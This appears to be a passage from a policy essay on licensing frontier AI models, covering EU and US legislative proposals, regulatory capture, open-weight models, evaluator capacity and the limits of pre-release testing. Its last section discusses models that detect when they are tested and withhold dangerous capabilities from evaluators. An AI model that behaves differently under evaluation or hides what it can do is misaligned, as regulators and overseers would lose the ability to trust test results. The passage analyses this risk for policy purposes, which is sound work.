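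These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Until the duties begin, providers do not have to carry out even a self-assessment.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which need no conformity assessment. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its most serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The European system is therefore closer to registration with inspections than to a licence.

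### Who would write the standard?

Many people were suspicious when Altman called for AI developers to be licensed in 2023, because a company that is already ahead can gain from rules that slow its rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the body that regulates it.

Developers can also capture a regulator by keeping its standards low. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Hashim objected that a weak law could also prevent a stronger one, though Anthropic would presumably say that a modest law is better than none.

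In September, a coalition of campaign groups asked senators to make the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. In a letter published by ARI (2026), one of the groups, they wrote that experience had shown that technology companies could not be allowed to set their own safety rules. Government standards would address the crudest form of regulatory capture, in which companies set the rules themselves. A subtler form would remain, because the officials writing the standards will need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers or may want to. The July FRONTIER bill would have required Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verification organisations were still independent, which would at least have made a gradual loss of independence easier to notice.

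Politicians could misuse a licence too. A government that can block a model might demand more favourable answers about itself, as China's does openly, or delay approving a model because the company's owner had annoyed the president. The best protection is to limit the grounds for refusal. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does this fairly well. It uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the Illinois law, and the harm must come through a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that evades control, so criticism of a politician could not qualify. "Unacceptably dangerous" would need a similar definition to offer the same protection.

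### Small developers and downloadable models

An examination takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Delay also hurts small companies more, since they may have only one product to sell.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors called it a risk-based framework when they introduced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the act, a start-up that had spent $200 million would not have to file, publish a framework or hire an auditor.

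Thresholds can exempt the wrong companies. The July bill's upper tiers require both high spending and revenue, so a company that spent $20 billion building a model for its own use and sold nothing would not even count as large. Its work could be more dangerous than a competitor's, because outsiders could not notice problems. New York and Illinois have the same gap. A threshold based on spending alone would close it and still exempt start-ups.

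Another fault of the computing threshold is that the July bill would let the regulator raise it but not lower it, although better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. It would then be far below the threshold, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it, even if the model was dangerous.

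Licensing is harder for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Revoking a licence has little effect once thousands of people have a copy of the model. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a test of the original may provide little information about the versions in circulation. The July FRONTIER bill sensibly treated the release of a model's weights as a change that requires a fresh report, but a report does not prevent the release.

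A licensing test before release is more valuable for an open model than for one on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall an open model. The examiners would need to retrain the model themselves, as a hostile user would, and test the result. A stricter standard would probably stop some useful releases, and researchers would lose most because they can study an open model far more freely than a closed one.

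A national licensing law can stop a domestic company from offering a model published abroad as a service, but it cannot stop a determined criminal from downloading the model. This weakens the argument for licensing when foreign open models are as capable as the domestic ones under test. If the foreign models are some months behind, licensing still delays the danger by those months, which could give hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

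### Could officials examine a model?

Balfour's objection that nobody in government knew enough to run a test is stronger for AI than it was for cars. Good evaluators are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than a ministry can. Commenting on one blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a release gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If officials fell behind, they would have to delay every release or approve models they had barely examined.

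The same commentary pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. If five companies each released six important models a year, and each model took ten evaluators four weeks, the work would occupy about 26 people full-time, compared with the 250 driving examiners Britain hired in 1935. Testing internal models would add a great deal of work, because a company may use many versions that it never releases, but an agency with even ten times as many evaluators would still be small. Recruiting 26 qualified people would be harder than paying them.

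Supporters of private verifiers doubt that a government could keep its methods up to date. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he said that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, and he argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

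Judging inspectors by outcomes is attractive when failures are frequent. If a garage passes cars with bad brakes, some of those brakes will soon fail on the road. Outcomes are a poor way to judge verifiers of AI models because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier approved ten models, and each had a 1% chance a year of causing a visible disaster, the verifier would keep its good record for about ten years on average. In the meantime, competition would favour the quickest and most agreeable verifiers. Officials would have to check verifiers' work directly, and would need much of the expertise that private verification was supposed to replace.

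### What a passed test predicts

The most serious objection is that a model's behaviour in a test may not predict what it does in use. Evaluators have limited time, while millions of users will try things that no evaluator considered. After release, developers can add tools that give a model new abilities. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

These problems affect a failed test much less than a passed one. If a model gives an evaluator correct instructions for making a dangerous virus, a regulator has good grounds to refuse approval. If it gives none, the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have withheld them.

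Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches six of them and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Of the roughly 90 models that pass, four are dangerous, so the test cuts the dangerous share from 10% to about 4.5%. If the dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and the test catches only two, nearly 9% of the approved models are dangerous. The regulator would then have done a great deal of work for very little benefit, and people might trust the approved models more than they should.

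A test that catches six dangerous models out of ten is well worth using when each could kill many people, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. Balfour would have given up such a test because he would have thought it created a false sense of security. A regulator could approve a model for limited use, at first by a small number of customers, and withdraw the approval if incident reports contradicted the test. Evaluators could also compare a model's answers in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use to check whether the test was predicting anything. They would need access to the developer's records after release, and an open-weight developer would have few.
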